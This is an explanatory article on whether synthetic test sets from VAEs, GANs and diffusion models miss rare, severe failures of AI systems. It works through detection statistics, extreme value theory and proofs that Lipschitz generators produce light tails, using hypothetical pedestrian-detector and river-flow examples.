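# Do test sets generated by VAEs and GANs cover rare, severe AI failures?

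## Rare failures, synthetic test sets and the statistics of extremes

Synthetic test data are artificial inputs that developers use to test an AI system, instead of or alongside real ones. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) make such data by training on a sample of real examples and producing new ones that resemble it. Both tend to reproduce common examples better than rare or extreme ones. The inputs on which an AI system fails badly are often rare too, so a test set from one of these models may leave out the inputs that matter most for safety. Researchers have studied separate steps of this argument, but no known study follows it from a generator underrepresenting rare inputs to a safety evaluation missing a severe failure as a result.

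In a hypothetical case, a carmaker tests a pedestrian detector on 1,000 street scenes produced by a generator trained on camera footage. The detector finds every pedestrian, and the carmaker ships it. Some weeks later, in daylight, a car fails to brake for a person carrying a mattress over a crossing, because the detector classifies the mattress as part of a parked van. The camera footage showed very few people with mattresses, and the generated scenes showed none.

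It would be easy to blame the generator for this, but 1,000 real scenes would probably have missed the mattress as well.

### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose that the scenes on which the detector fails make up one in 10,000 of the scenes that cars meet, and call that probability p. One randomly chosen scene misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent scenes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that n tests find at least one failure is therefore

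1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 1,000, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 9.5%. The detector would therefore have passed a test on a random sample of real footage about nine times out of ten. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the carmaker needs about 30,000 scenes. Kaur (2026) gives the exact figure as 29,956 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

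| Failure probability per test | Chance that 1,000 tests find a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 299,572 |

The generator affects this calculation through p. If it produces the failing scenes at a tenth of their real frequency, the carmaker is in the bottom row of the table without knowing it. Its 30,000 scenes then have a 26% chance of revealing the failure, and it would need about 300,000 to restore the 95% chance. That may be feasible, since extra scenes are easy to generate, but the carmaker would have to know that the factor is ten. If the generator never produces a person behind a mattress, p is zero and the failure won't appear however many scenes the carmaker generates.

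A test suite that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If n independent tests all pass, the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials as enough for bounds of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001. The carmaker's 1,000 failure-free scenes would give a bound of 0.3%, thirty times the true rate in the example. According to *R-BED*, even this weak bound holds only if the trials come from the operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in use.

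Kaur gives a short argument for why that condition matters so much. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of inputs in use, and suppose that all the failures lie in a region where inputs from Q almost never fall and inputs from P almost always do. A system could then pass any number of tests drawn from Q and still be nearly certain to fail under P. Kaur was writing about benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts for language models. In a generated test suite, Q is the distribution of the generator's output, and a generator that produces few inputs in some region gives a mild version of the Q in Kaur's argument. The carmaker therefore can't apply the bound to the road without a reason to think that P and Q agree where the failures are.

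The formula also assumes independent tests. Benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, so Kaur applies a standard correction. If each family has m prompts with a correlation ρ between them, n prompts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the equivalent number of independent prompts is about 29% of n. Generated test sets can do better because a generator can start every example from a fresh random draw. They lose this advantage if the developer makes many small variations on a few starting scenes.

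A system that has a failure probability of one in 10,000 and handles a million inputs a day would fail about 100 times a day, because the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that an evaluation can miss failures even when its queries come from the right distribution, because deployment involves orders of magnitude more queries.

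### Why developers generate test data, and how VAEs and GANs do it

Synthetic data can be produced in large volumes, and it can also supplement real examples where these are scarce. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of synthetic data for rare events, give the examples of market crashes, natural disasters and pandemics, which are too few in the historical record for a model to learn from. Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data when the real inputs are medical or personal records. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes it as a way to train and test models with less need for large, sensitive or proprietary datasets. Some tests would also be dangerous with real people. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give this as a reason for testing cars and aircraft in simulation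 during development. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that large-scale testing of AI therapy systems on real vulnerable users is neither ethical nor feasible.

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) argues for synthetic data on grounds of safety as well as the expense of manual collection. Developers who rely on real data can harden a model against a rare edge case only after the failure has happened in deployment, whereas synthetic data can supply such cases in advance. However, Gu and colleagues observe that GANs and VAEs often concentrate on the dense regions of the data and produce typical samples. A hand-built simulator does not have this weakness, because an engineer can add rare objects directly, while a VAE or GAN has only its training examples to draw on. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) cites work that used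 the driving simulator CARLA to make labelled images of fire hydrants and crosswalks, and an engineer could place a mattress on the crossing in the same way.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a real example x, such as an image, and computes a mean and a spread for each entry in a list of numbers, the latent vector z. The training procedure draws a z with that mean and spread and passes it to the decoder, which computes from it a probability distribution over examples. Training adjusts both networks so as to raise the quantity

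E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E is high when the decoder gives the original example a high probability, so it rewards faithful reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it penalises the encoder when its distribution q for the example strays from a fixed reference distribution p(z), usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. This penalty makes generation possible because it keeps the latent vectors of real examples roughly where the bell curve has its mass. The developer can then draw a random z from the bell curve and decode it into a new example without the encoder. When neighbouring latent vectors stand for distinct examples, the decoder tends to output an average of them, a fault called over-smoothing.

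The GAN has no encoder. In the design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed, the generator G turns a random latent vector directly into an example, and a second network, the discriminator D, receives real and generated examples and computes for each the probability that it is real. Training plays the two against each other over the value

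E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Updates to the discriminator raise this value as it gets better at telling real examples from generated ones, and updates to the generator lower it as more of its output passes for real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the value reaches its optimum exactly when the generated distribution equals the real one. Such a generator would produce every rare case at its true frequency, so the definition of a GAN does not imply that it will lose them. In practice, finite networks fall short of this optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned in 2014 that this can happen when the generator maps too many latent vectors to the same output, a failure now called mode collapse.

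VAE and GAN training both optimise averages over the training examples. A kind of scene that makes up one ten-thousandth of the footage carries about one ten-thousandth of the weight, so a generator can omit it with little effect on its overall score. The detection formula also applies to the footage, and it gives a random sample of 10,000 real scenes a 37% chance of containing no one-in-10,000 case. A generator has no example to learn from if its training data lack the case.

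### Three meanings of "the tail"

In this literature, "tail" has several meanings, and an argument about one often fails for another. An extreme value is an unusually large or small value of a measured quantity, such as a river's water level or the brightness of an image. A rare case is a kind of example that seldom occurs, whether or not any of its measurable properties are extreme. A rare failure is an input that causes an improbable but severe failure in the system under test, or the output the system gives in response.

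An extreme value, a rare kind of scene and a detector failure can each occur without the other two, as three more invented street scenes show. The brightest of a million noon scenes is extreme in brightness, but it belongs to the most common kind of scene, and the detector may handle it well. A person leading a goat over the crossing is a rare case at an ordinary distance in ordinary light, and the detector may handle that too. The detector may also lose track of an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary coat once in 10,000 frames, because of a quirk in how the network processes that arrangement of pixels.

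Measurements on language models give some support to this last pattern, failure without an obviously strange input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested mathematical language models on word-problem templates with interchangeable names, drinks, places and numbers. Failures were spread about evenly across the names, drinks and places, but clustered at a few specific values of certain numerical parameters, which need not be large or small. On one template, the estimated failure probability of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was about 2 in 10,000. A wrong answer to a word problem is not a severe outcome, so the result is evidence that rare failures can occur on inputs that don't look unusual, but not of how often dangerous failures do.

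The mattress is a rare case and a rare failure, but it involves no extreme value. Combinations of ordinary values can also be rare and lead to failure. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, gives the example of one car following another. Most combinations of distance and speed are harmless, but near the edge of safe operation, the cars collide if the one in front brakes abruptly. A gap of 20 metres is normal in town and a speed of 110 kilometres per hour is normal on a motorway, but the two together are dangerous. A generator could match the real distributions of gaps and speeds separately and still hardly ever produce this combination.

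### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A developer may want to know whether a certain failure exists, or how often it will happen. Corso and colleagues treat these as different tasks. Falsification means searching for any input that makes the system violate its safety requirement, while failure probability estimation means estimating the expected share of violations when inputs occur at their real frequencies. An evaluation suite needs at least one example of a given kind of failure to cover it, and must also have the correct frequencies to estimate the failure rate.

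A suite that is excellent for finding failures can therefore be useless, as it stands, for estimating their rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the carmaker fills half of a 10,000-scene suite with fog, although fog makes up 1% of driving. The detector fails on 100 of the 5,000 foggy scenes and on 5 of the 5,000 clear ones, a raw failure rate of 1.05%. Weighting each condition by its share of real driving gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%, roughly a ninth of the raw rate.

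*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes making this kind of correction for each class, using the class's share of the test cases and its modelled probability of occurring in use. DNV describes a finer version, importance sampling, which weights each test outcome by how likely the scenario is in normal operation relative to how often the tests draw it. This is hard with a GAN because the weight depends on the probability that the generator produces the example, and Goodfellow and colleagues name the lack of an explicit formula for this probability as a main disadvantage of their method. VAE training gives only a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability. Weighting by class is still possible if someone knows the classes and how often they occur, but it cannot correct for a class missing from the suite, because that class has no results to weight.

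Checking whether a test set covers a given kind of failure also requires that somebody has thought of that kind. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address the kinds nobody has thought of. They bound the probability that the next output will contain a failure unlike any seen so far, much as an ecologist estimates the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it falls below a chosen tolerance. They also prove that under their conditions the probability of an unseen failure shrinks to zero as testing continues. In the basic version, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and an extension allows for a known difference between the two. A generator with missing cases creates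 an unknown difference. Applied naively to a generated test set, the method would indicate that no new kinds of failure remain once the generator had produced every kind it can, even if others could still occur on real roads.

### Exceedances and the tail index

Extreme values are values of a number, so they have a well-developed mathematical theory that rare cases lack. For a measured quantity X and a high threshold u, an observation above u is called an exceedance, and X − u is its excess. Extreme value theory describes the distribution of these excesses as u rises.

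de Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, explains the idea with a light bulb. If the bulb has already burned for t hours, how much longer will it last? Suppose that its lifetime follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the probability of lasting longer than x is e^(−x). The probability of lasting x more hours after the first t is then e^(−(t+x)) / e^(−t), which is e^(−x) again. The excess has the same distribution at every threshold.

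In one Pareto distribution, by comparison, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for x of at least 1. An observation above a threshold u then exceeds u by more than x with probability u² / (u + x)², or (1 + x/u)^(−2). The typical excess therefore grows in proportion to the threshold, and a quarter of the observations above u also lie above 2u, however large u is.

The generalized Pareto distribution contains both patterns. The probability that an excess is at most x is

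H(x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a positive scale and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes 1 − e^(−x/σ), the exponential distribution. The Pareto example fits it exactly, with ξ = 1/2 and σ = u/2. When ξ is negative there is a ceiling that no value can pass; the uniform distribution, with ξ = −1, is the simplest instance in the table of special cases in *Dr. Neurosymbolic* (2022). Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023), in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if ξ is above zero and light-tailed if it is zero or below. (They and others also use the name "tail index" for 1/ξ, so the same term can stand for a number that moves in the opposite direction.)

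In the exponential example, one observation in 10,000 exceeds 9.2 and one in a million exceeds 13.8, so an event a hundred times rarer is only 50% larger. In the Pareto example, the corresponding levels are 100 and 1,000, so the rarer event is ten times as large.

*Residual life time at great age* (De Haan and Balkema, 1974) and *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) established the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which justifies using the generalized Pareto distribution for excesses over a high threshold. Under a mild condition on X, there is one value of ξ, and a scale σ(u) for each threshold u, such that the largest gap between the true distribution of the excesses and the generalized Pareto distribution shrinks to zero as u approaches the top of X's range. X itself need not follow any familiar distribution. Pickands notes that the condition holds for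 all common continuous distributions. A five-grade severity score does not meet it, because the top grade has positive probability and there is nothing beyond it to extrapolate to.

If the excesses over a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, then raising the threshold by t also leaves the tail index ξ unchanged and changes the scale from σ to σ + ξt. *Extreme-value statistics of curl-of-vorticity precursor peaks in perturbed Taylor-Green vortex turbulence* (2026) uses this property in a study of extreme events in fluid flow. Because of this property, an analyst can estimate ξ from exceedances of a moderately high threshold, where there are still enough observations, and draw conclusions about levels that the data never reach. Estimating ξ on both real and generated data allows a direct comparison of their tails. For a standard VAE, the result is partly known in advance,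 because Lafon and colleagues prove that each quantity in its output is light-tailed, even if the real quantity behaves like the Pareto example.

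## What extreme value theory proves about VAE and GAN outputs

Lafon and colleagues' result for VAEs, like similar results for GANs, rests on a limit to how steeply a neural network's output can change. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

for every pair of inputs a and b. Moving the input by one unit then never moves the output by more than L units. The function 3x qualifies with L = 3. The functions x² and e^x do not, because they get steeper without end.

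Most neural networks are Lipschitz. A linear layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and so does ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network applies such operations one after another, so its Lipschitz constant L is at most the product of their factors. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) proves that every feed-forward network of finite size, with finite weights and a standard activation function, is Lipschitz. A larger network may have a larger, but still finite, L.

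### Why a network cannot make a light tail heavy

Suppose a developer tests a flood-warning system on generated river flows. The real flow X, measured in multiples of the river's lowest flow, follows the Pareto distribution described earlier, so it exceeds x with probability 1/x² and has a tail index of 1/2. The generator starts from a single Gaussian noise value z.

To reproduce the real flows exactly, the generator would have to map each noise value to the flow with the same probability of being exceeded. The slope of that map is about 13 at a flow of 10, about 200 at a flow of 100 and about 2,500 at a flow of 1,000. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that any smooth invertible map from a light-tailed distribution to a heavy-tailed one has an unbounded slope, so it can't be Lipschitz. The paper studies normalizing flows, which are generators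 built from invertible networks. In one of its tests, the noise had an estimated tail coefficient of 0.15 and the target had one of 0.81. The trained generator's output had the same estimated coefficient as the noise, 0.15.

The same conclusion holds for any number of noise variables. A Lipschitz function satisfies ‖f(z)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + L‖z‖, so the size of its output is at most a constant plus L times the size of the noise. For Gaussian noise, every power of ‖z‖ has a finite average, so every power of the output's size does too. But the average of X² for the river flows is infinite. Any quantity with a tail index ξ above zero has an infinite average for every power above 1/ξ, so a Lipschitz network can't produce it from Gaussian noise. *Copula & Marginal Flows* (Wiese, Knobloch and Korn, 2019) gives an early result of this kind and a bound on the tail of the generator's output.

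This is consistent with the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues that an ideal GAN reproduces the real distribution, because they let the generator be any function, including one whose slope grows without limit.

### Three common GAN designs

*Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) builds on work by Wiese and colleagues and shows how a GAN's design determines the tail of its output, regardless of the training data.

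Some GANs use bounded noise, such as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. If every noise value lies within a distance c of some point z₀, every output lies within Lc of f(z₀), so no output can exceed a fixed limit. A tanh or sigmoid layer in the middle of a generator also limits the output, because those functions map any number into a fixed interval. Huster and colleagues trained a GAN with uniform noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have a tail index of 1, and every sample it generated lay between −15 and 15. A flood-warning developer using such a generator would never see a flow above its limit, no matter how many samples they drew.

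Gaussian noise removes the automatic ceiling. A network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its graph consists of straight segments joined at a finite number of kinks. With one noise value z, the output beyond the last kink is wz + b for some slope w and offset b. If w is positive, outputs from this segment exceed a high level x with probability

P(z > (x − b)/w),

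which is the Gaussian tail again, only stretched and shifted. If very negative noise values also lead to high outputs, the tail is a mixture of two Gaussian tails, and the one from the steeper segment eventually dominates. Training can move the kinks and change w and b, but the tail beyond the last kink stays Gaussian.

Huster and colleagues' written proof covers only one noise variable, but practical generators use dozens or hundreds. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, extend the result to any number of Gaussian noise variables and to Lipschitz networks that need not be piecewise linear. They compare the average output above a threshold t with t itself. Among real river flows above t, the average flow is 2t, however high t is. For a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, the ratio of that average to t falls towards 1 as t rises,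 so outputs that pass a very high threshold exceed it by only a small fraction on average. Oriol and Miot conclude that if the output has a tail index, the index is zero or below, but they leave open whether the output of every Lipschitz generator has one.

Developers with heavy-tailed data often train the GAN on the data's logarithms and exponentiate its output. The exponential function is not Lipschitz, so the argument above does not apply directly. But if the network's output before exponentiation has a Gaussian tail, the exponentiated output has a lognormal tail, and Huster and colleagues point out that a lognormal distribution still has a tail index of zero. Its tail is heavier than any exponential tail but lighter than any Pareto tail.

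Jaini and colleagues use a different definition of "heavy-tailed". They call X heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ, and the lognormal distribution meets that condition. An exponentiated GAN is therefore heavy-tailed by their definition and light-tailed by the definition based on ξ.

### The extra randomness in a VAE

A GAN's output is a fixed function of its noise, but a VAE adds a second random step. In the standard version, the decoder maps the latent vector z to a mean μ(z) and a spread σ(z), and the sampler draws the output from a Gaussian with that mean and spread. Because the spread can grow with z, an unusual draw can land even further from the mean when the latent vector is also unusual. The proof for GANs does not rule out a heavy tail from this combination.

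Lafon and colleagues rule out a heavy tail by showing that u^a · P(X > u) shrinks to zero as u grows, for every positive power a. This fails for a heavy-tailed quantity when a is large enough. For the river flows, P(X > u) is 1/u², so at a = 3 the product is u, which grows without limit.

The proof divides the ways an output can exceed u into two cases. In one, the mean μ(z) is at least u. Because μ is Lipschitz, μ(z) is at most k‖z‖ + b for some constants k and b, so the latent vector z must be at least (u − b)/k long. The probability that a Gaussian vector is this long falls faster than any power of u.

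In the other group, the mean lies below u and the final draw has to make up the difference. The probability of that is at most

exp(−((u − μ(z)) / (√2 σ(z)))²).

For any fixed z, this probability falls to zero faster than any power of u. It falls more slowly for longer latent vectors, which have larger spreads, so Lafon and colleagues need to check that these vectors do not together produce a heavy tail. The spread is also Lipschitz, so it grows at most in proportion to ‖z‖. The bound on the probability, multiplied by u^a, therefore never exceeds a fixed power of ‖z‖, whatever u is. That power has a finite average over Gaussian latent vectors, so they can take the limit inside the average, which shows that the average probability times u^a goes to zero. The argument applies separately to each quantity in the output.

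Lafon and colleagues assume that μ and σ are both piecewise linear, so their proof does not cover the many VAE implementations that have the network compute the logarithm of the spread and then exponentiate it. The calculation with averages of powers does cover them, because the exponential of a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise still has finite averages for all its powers. The output therefore does too, so its tail index cannot be above zero.

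### The cost in a test suite

How much does this matter for the flood-warning system? Suppose that the generator matches the real flows at the 99% point, which is 10, and at the 99.9% point, which is 31.6. Such a generator would look good in most comparisons with real data. Suppose also that its tail is exponential from the 99% point on. The probability of exceedance falls tenfold between 10 and 31.6, a distance of 21.6, and it keeps falling tenfold over every further 21.6. The probability of a flow above 100 is then

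0.001 × 10^(−(100 − 31.6)/21.6),

or about 7 in 10 million. The real probability is 1 in 10,000. A suite of 100,000 generated flows contains 0.07 flows above 100 on average, where 100,000 real ones would contain 10.

The table gives the expected number of flows above each of four levels in 100,000 samples. All the generators agree with the real data at the levels 10 and 31.6, and differ only in the kind of tail that passes through those points.

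| Flow above | Real data | Lognormal tail | Exponential tail | Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 267 | 345 | 369 |
| 50 | 40 | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.004 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

If the warning system fails at flows above 100, the developer needs about 30,000 real flows for a 95% chance of including one. With the exponential tail, the same chance requires about 4.4 million generated flows. The developer could generate that many, but couldn't tell from the match at 10 and 31.6 that so many were needed.

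The loss also lowers estimates of severity. Real flows above 31.6 average 63.2, while those from the exponential generator average 41.0. If flood damage is proportional to flow, the generated suite underestimates average damage on the worst 0.1% of days by about a third.

The lognormal generator does much better than the exponential one, although both have a tail index of zero. It produces 58% of the expected number of flows above 100. Its shortfall becomes severe further out, and above 1,000 it produces about one twenty-seventh of the real number. Two generators with the same tail index can therefore differ by a factor of more than 80 in how many flows they produce above a level that matters for testing.

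### Heavy-tailed noise and its limits

Since a Lipschitz network cannot make the tail of its noise heavier, the obvious remedy is to start with heavy-tailed noise. Huster and colleagues' Pareto GAN draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and computes the noise value

Z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ,

which follows a generalized Pareto distribution with tail index ξ. Beyond the last kink, the network again only stretches and shifts its input. Unless the output has a ceiling, its tail index is therefore ξ as well. When several output quantities need different indexes, the generator can raise the size of each one to its own power β, which multiplies its index by β.

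With this method, the developer has to supply the tail index, either by estimating it from the training data or by using prior knowledge. The network won't correct a wrong value, because its output has the same tail index as the noise.

Heavy-tailed noise also makes training harder. GANs are often trained to minimize the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This distance can be infinite when the distributions have a tail index of 1 or more. Huster and colleagues therefore measure the distance between values as |x − y|^(1/γ) instead of |x − y|, which keeps the objective finite as long as γ is larger than both distributions' tail indexes. Oriol and Miot still describe GANs with heavy-tailed noise as hard to train and numerically unstable.

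*Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions* (De Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Pareto noise but drops the discriminator. The method generates K values, takes one real value, and counts how many generated values lie below it. If the generated and real values follow the same distribution, every count from 0 to K is equally likely, so training pushes the distribution of counts towards uniformity.

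The generator can miss combinations of extremes even if it has the right tail index for each quantity. Lafon and colleagues consider a ReLU network with non-negative outputs whose inputs are n independent, heavy-tailed noise variables with the same tail index. They prove that the network's most extreme outputs concentrate along at most n directions.

For example, suppose a model generates flows for two rivers from independent noise values Z₁ and Z₂, each of which exceeds x with probability 1/x². The flow is 3Z₁ + Z₂ in one river and Z₁ + 2Z₂ in the other. When Z₁ is above 100, the chance that Z₂ is also above 100 is 1 in 10,000, so an extreme flood almost always comes from a single large noise value. If that value is Z₁, the flows are in a ratio of about 3 to 1, and if it is Z₂, they are in a ratio of about 1 to 2. Real floods might come in every ratio. A warning system that fails only when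 both rivers carry the same very high flow could therefore pass a test with a large number of generated floods, even though each river's flow has the correct tail index.

More complicated networks behave the same way because they are linear far from the centre. The limit is less serious when there are many noise variables and few output quantities. For example, 200 noise variables can give up to 200 directions, which might cover the possible ratios between two rivers quite finely but would cover very little of the space of combinations for a hundred measuring stations.

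Lafon and colleagues avoid the restriction by generating an event's overall size and its direction separately. One VAE draws the total flow from a heavy-tailed distribution. A second VAE then draws each river's share of that flow from a continuous range. The first VAE also learns the tail index from the data, so the developer doesn't have to supply it.

### Diffusion models

Many recent image generators are diffusion models rather than VAEs or GANs. During training, a diffusion model adds Gaussian noise to real examples in small steps, and a network learns to reverse those steps. To generate an example, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, usually adding a little fresh noise each time.

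Tam and Dunson extend the light-tail result to these models. They collect the starting noise and all the fresh noise into one long Gaussian vector. Each step is a Lipschitz function, so the final output is a Lipschitz function of that vector, and its tail is no heavier than a Gaussian's. In a simulation, they trained several GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The generated samples matched the centre of the data well but contained none of its outliers. They could not train a VAE on these data.

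The constant L in their theorem for diffusion models is the product of the constants of all the steps, so a thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% give an L of about 21,000. In *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025) obtain a bound that does not grow with the number of steps, but only when the generation process is a contraction, which means it brings points closer together.

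Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, attribute the difficulty to the distribution from which generation starts. Heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite amount of Gaussian noise, but the model starts from a Gaussian distribution, so its tail is wrong from the start. They prove a bound on the final error for any real distribution, provided that generation starts from a suitable distribution and stops slightly early. They propose a heavy-tailed normalizing flow as the starting distribution. Other researchers have replaced the Gaussian noise in training with heavy-tailed noise, but Fassina and colleagues consider the evidence for this approach too limited to specific settings.

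The network's own errors add to the mismatch at the start. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) derives the best accuracy any method can achieve when learning the denoising function from a given number of heavy-tailed examples.

Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, applies the logarithm remedy to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The method replaces each value x with log(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, trains an ordinary model on the result, and reverses the transformation after generation. The Lipschitz barrier remains under the definition based on ξ, although Pachebat presents the method as a way around it. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity has an exponential tail, but a Lipschitz map from Gaussian noise produces only a Gaussian one. All powers of the final output therefore have finite averages, and its tail index is no higher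 than zero. The method still beat specialised heavy-tailed models on measures of extreme values in a benchmark of 144 configurations. The lognormal column of the table suggests that this is possible because a generator with an index of zero can come close to the real tail over the range that a test covers.

### From a light tail to a missed failure

The theorems about tail indexes describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but a test suite is finite and the system under test fails at a particular level. In the table, the exponential generator produces 345 flows above 20, while the real river produces 250. If the warning system began to fail at 20, testers would find the failure more readily with the generated suite than with real data, but they would overestimate its rate.

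Tam and Dunson also use a bound that holds at every threshold. For a single output quantity X with mean m and independent standard Gaussian noise,

P(|X − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)).

For a generator to produce values 100 above its mean once in 10,000 samples, L must be at least 22. A neural network can easily have an L that large. Four layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 5 can have an L as high as 625, and then the right-hand side for t = 100 is greater than 1, so the bound excludes nothing. A piecewise linear generator can follow the river's true distribution up to values of 100 or 1,000 if it has enough kinks in the right places.

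A shortage of training examples usually prevents this. In 10,000 recorded flows, only one on average exceeds 100, so training has almost no data to fit above that level. The shortage probably also explains part of Tam and Dunson's Cauchy result, since a steep enough network could have produced some outlying values. They found a similar pattern in real data when they trained a GAN on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices. The GAN reproduced the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones. The theorem guarantees a shortfall at sufficiently extreme values, but experiments like these are needed to find where it begins.

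A generator with Gaussian noise and no ceiling rarely produces very large flows, but it can produce flows of any size. A developer who only wants to find failures can make large flows more common by widening the noise. For the Gaussian generator in the table, a flow above 100 requires a noise value above 5.5, and doubling the spread of the noise would raise the number of such flows from 0.002 to about 300 in 100,000. These flows would come from the last straight segment of the network, where it had few or no training examples, so their other features might not be realistic. With bounded noise, the developer can exceed the ceiling only by using noise values outside the range used in training.

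The theorems hardly apply to the inputs of many AI systems. The brightness of a pixel has a fixed maximum, so real images are light-tailed in brightness, and it does no harm if generated images are too. Text is a sequence of symbols from a finite list. A few of its measurable properties, such as length, might be heavy-tailed, but a dangerous request need not be extreme in any of them. The theorems matter most for systems whose inputs include unbounded or very wide-ranging quantities, such as river flows, insurance claims and market returns, and then only if the real quantity is heavy-tailed.

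The theorems also do not cover failures that occur at ordinary values, such as the one with the mattress. A generator could have the correct tail index for every quantity and produce every combination of extremes, and still leave out people carrying mattresses.

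## How VAE averaging and GAN mode collapse lose rare cases

A generator can fail to produce people with mattresses even if its training footage contains some. A VAE tends to blend a rare case into a common one, while a GAN tends to leave it out.

### Why a VAE outputs averages

VAE training rewards faithful reconstruction and applies a KL penalty when the encoder's latent vectors stray from the bell curve. Many implementations use a Gaussian decoder with a mean μ(z) and a fixed spread s. Apart from a constant, the reconstruction term for an example x is then

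−‖x − μ(z)‖² / (2s²),

so the decoder does best when its mean is as close as possible to the real example in squared distance.

The encoder adds randomness, however, so different examples can lead to the same latent vector z. The decoder receives only z and has to choose one mean for all of them. Setting the derivative of the expected squared distance to zero gives

μ(z) = Σ wᵢ(z) xᵢ, with wᵢ(z) = q(z | xᵢ) / Σⱼ q(z | xⱼ).

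Here q(z | xᵢ) is the probability density the encoder assigns to z given example i. The best output is therefore a weighted average of training examples, with the most weight on those most likely to produce z. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) derives this formula, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an equivalent one.

Suppose that 99% of the examples in one region of latent vectors have the value 0 and 1% have the value 10. The best mean is 0.1. If the decoder also learns its spread, the best spread is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or about 1. The probability of an output above 9 is then about 2 in 10 billion billion, compared with 1 in 100 for real examples. Developers often skip the final random draw and use the mean itself, so every output is 0.1, which matches no real example. If 0 represented a pixel of an empty crossing and 10 a pixel of a mattress,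 the generated image would show an empty crossing with a 1% tint of mattress.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) shows the same effect in a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. Training with squared error made the network average over many slightly different positions, so the ears almost vanished and the eyes blurred. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) reports that a VAE trained on handwritten digits generated its fuzzy digits from regions where the encoder had placed very different images, while digits from other regions were mostly clear.

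### When the encoder keeps rare cases apart

*Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, attributes the blur to the Gaussian decoder, but Rezende and Viola argue that the encoder must also fail to tell examples apart. They consider an encoder of unlimited capacity, which can divide the latent vectors into equally probable, non-overlapping regions, one for each training example. The decoder can then reproduce every example exactly. If one of 10,000 training scenes shows a mattress, so does one in 10,000 generated scenes, but this VAE generates only copies of its training data.

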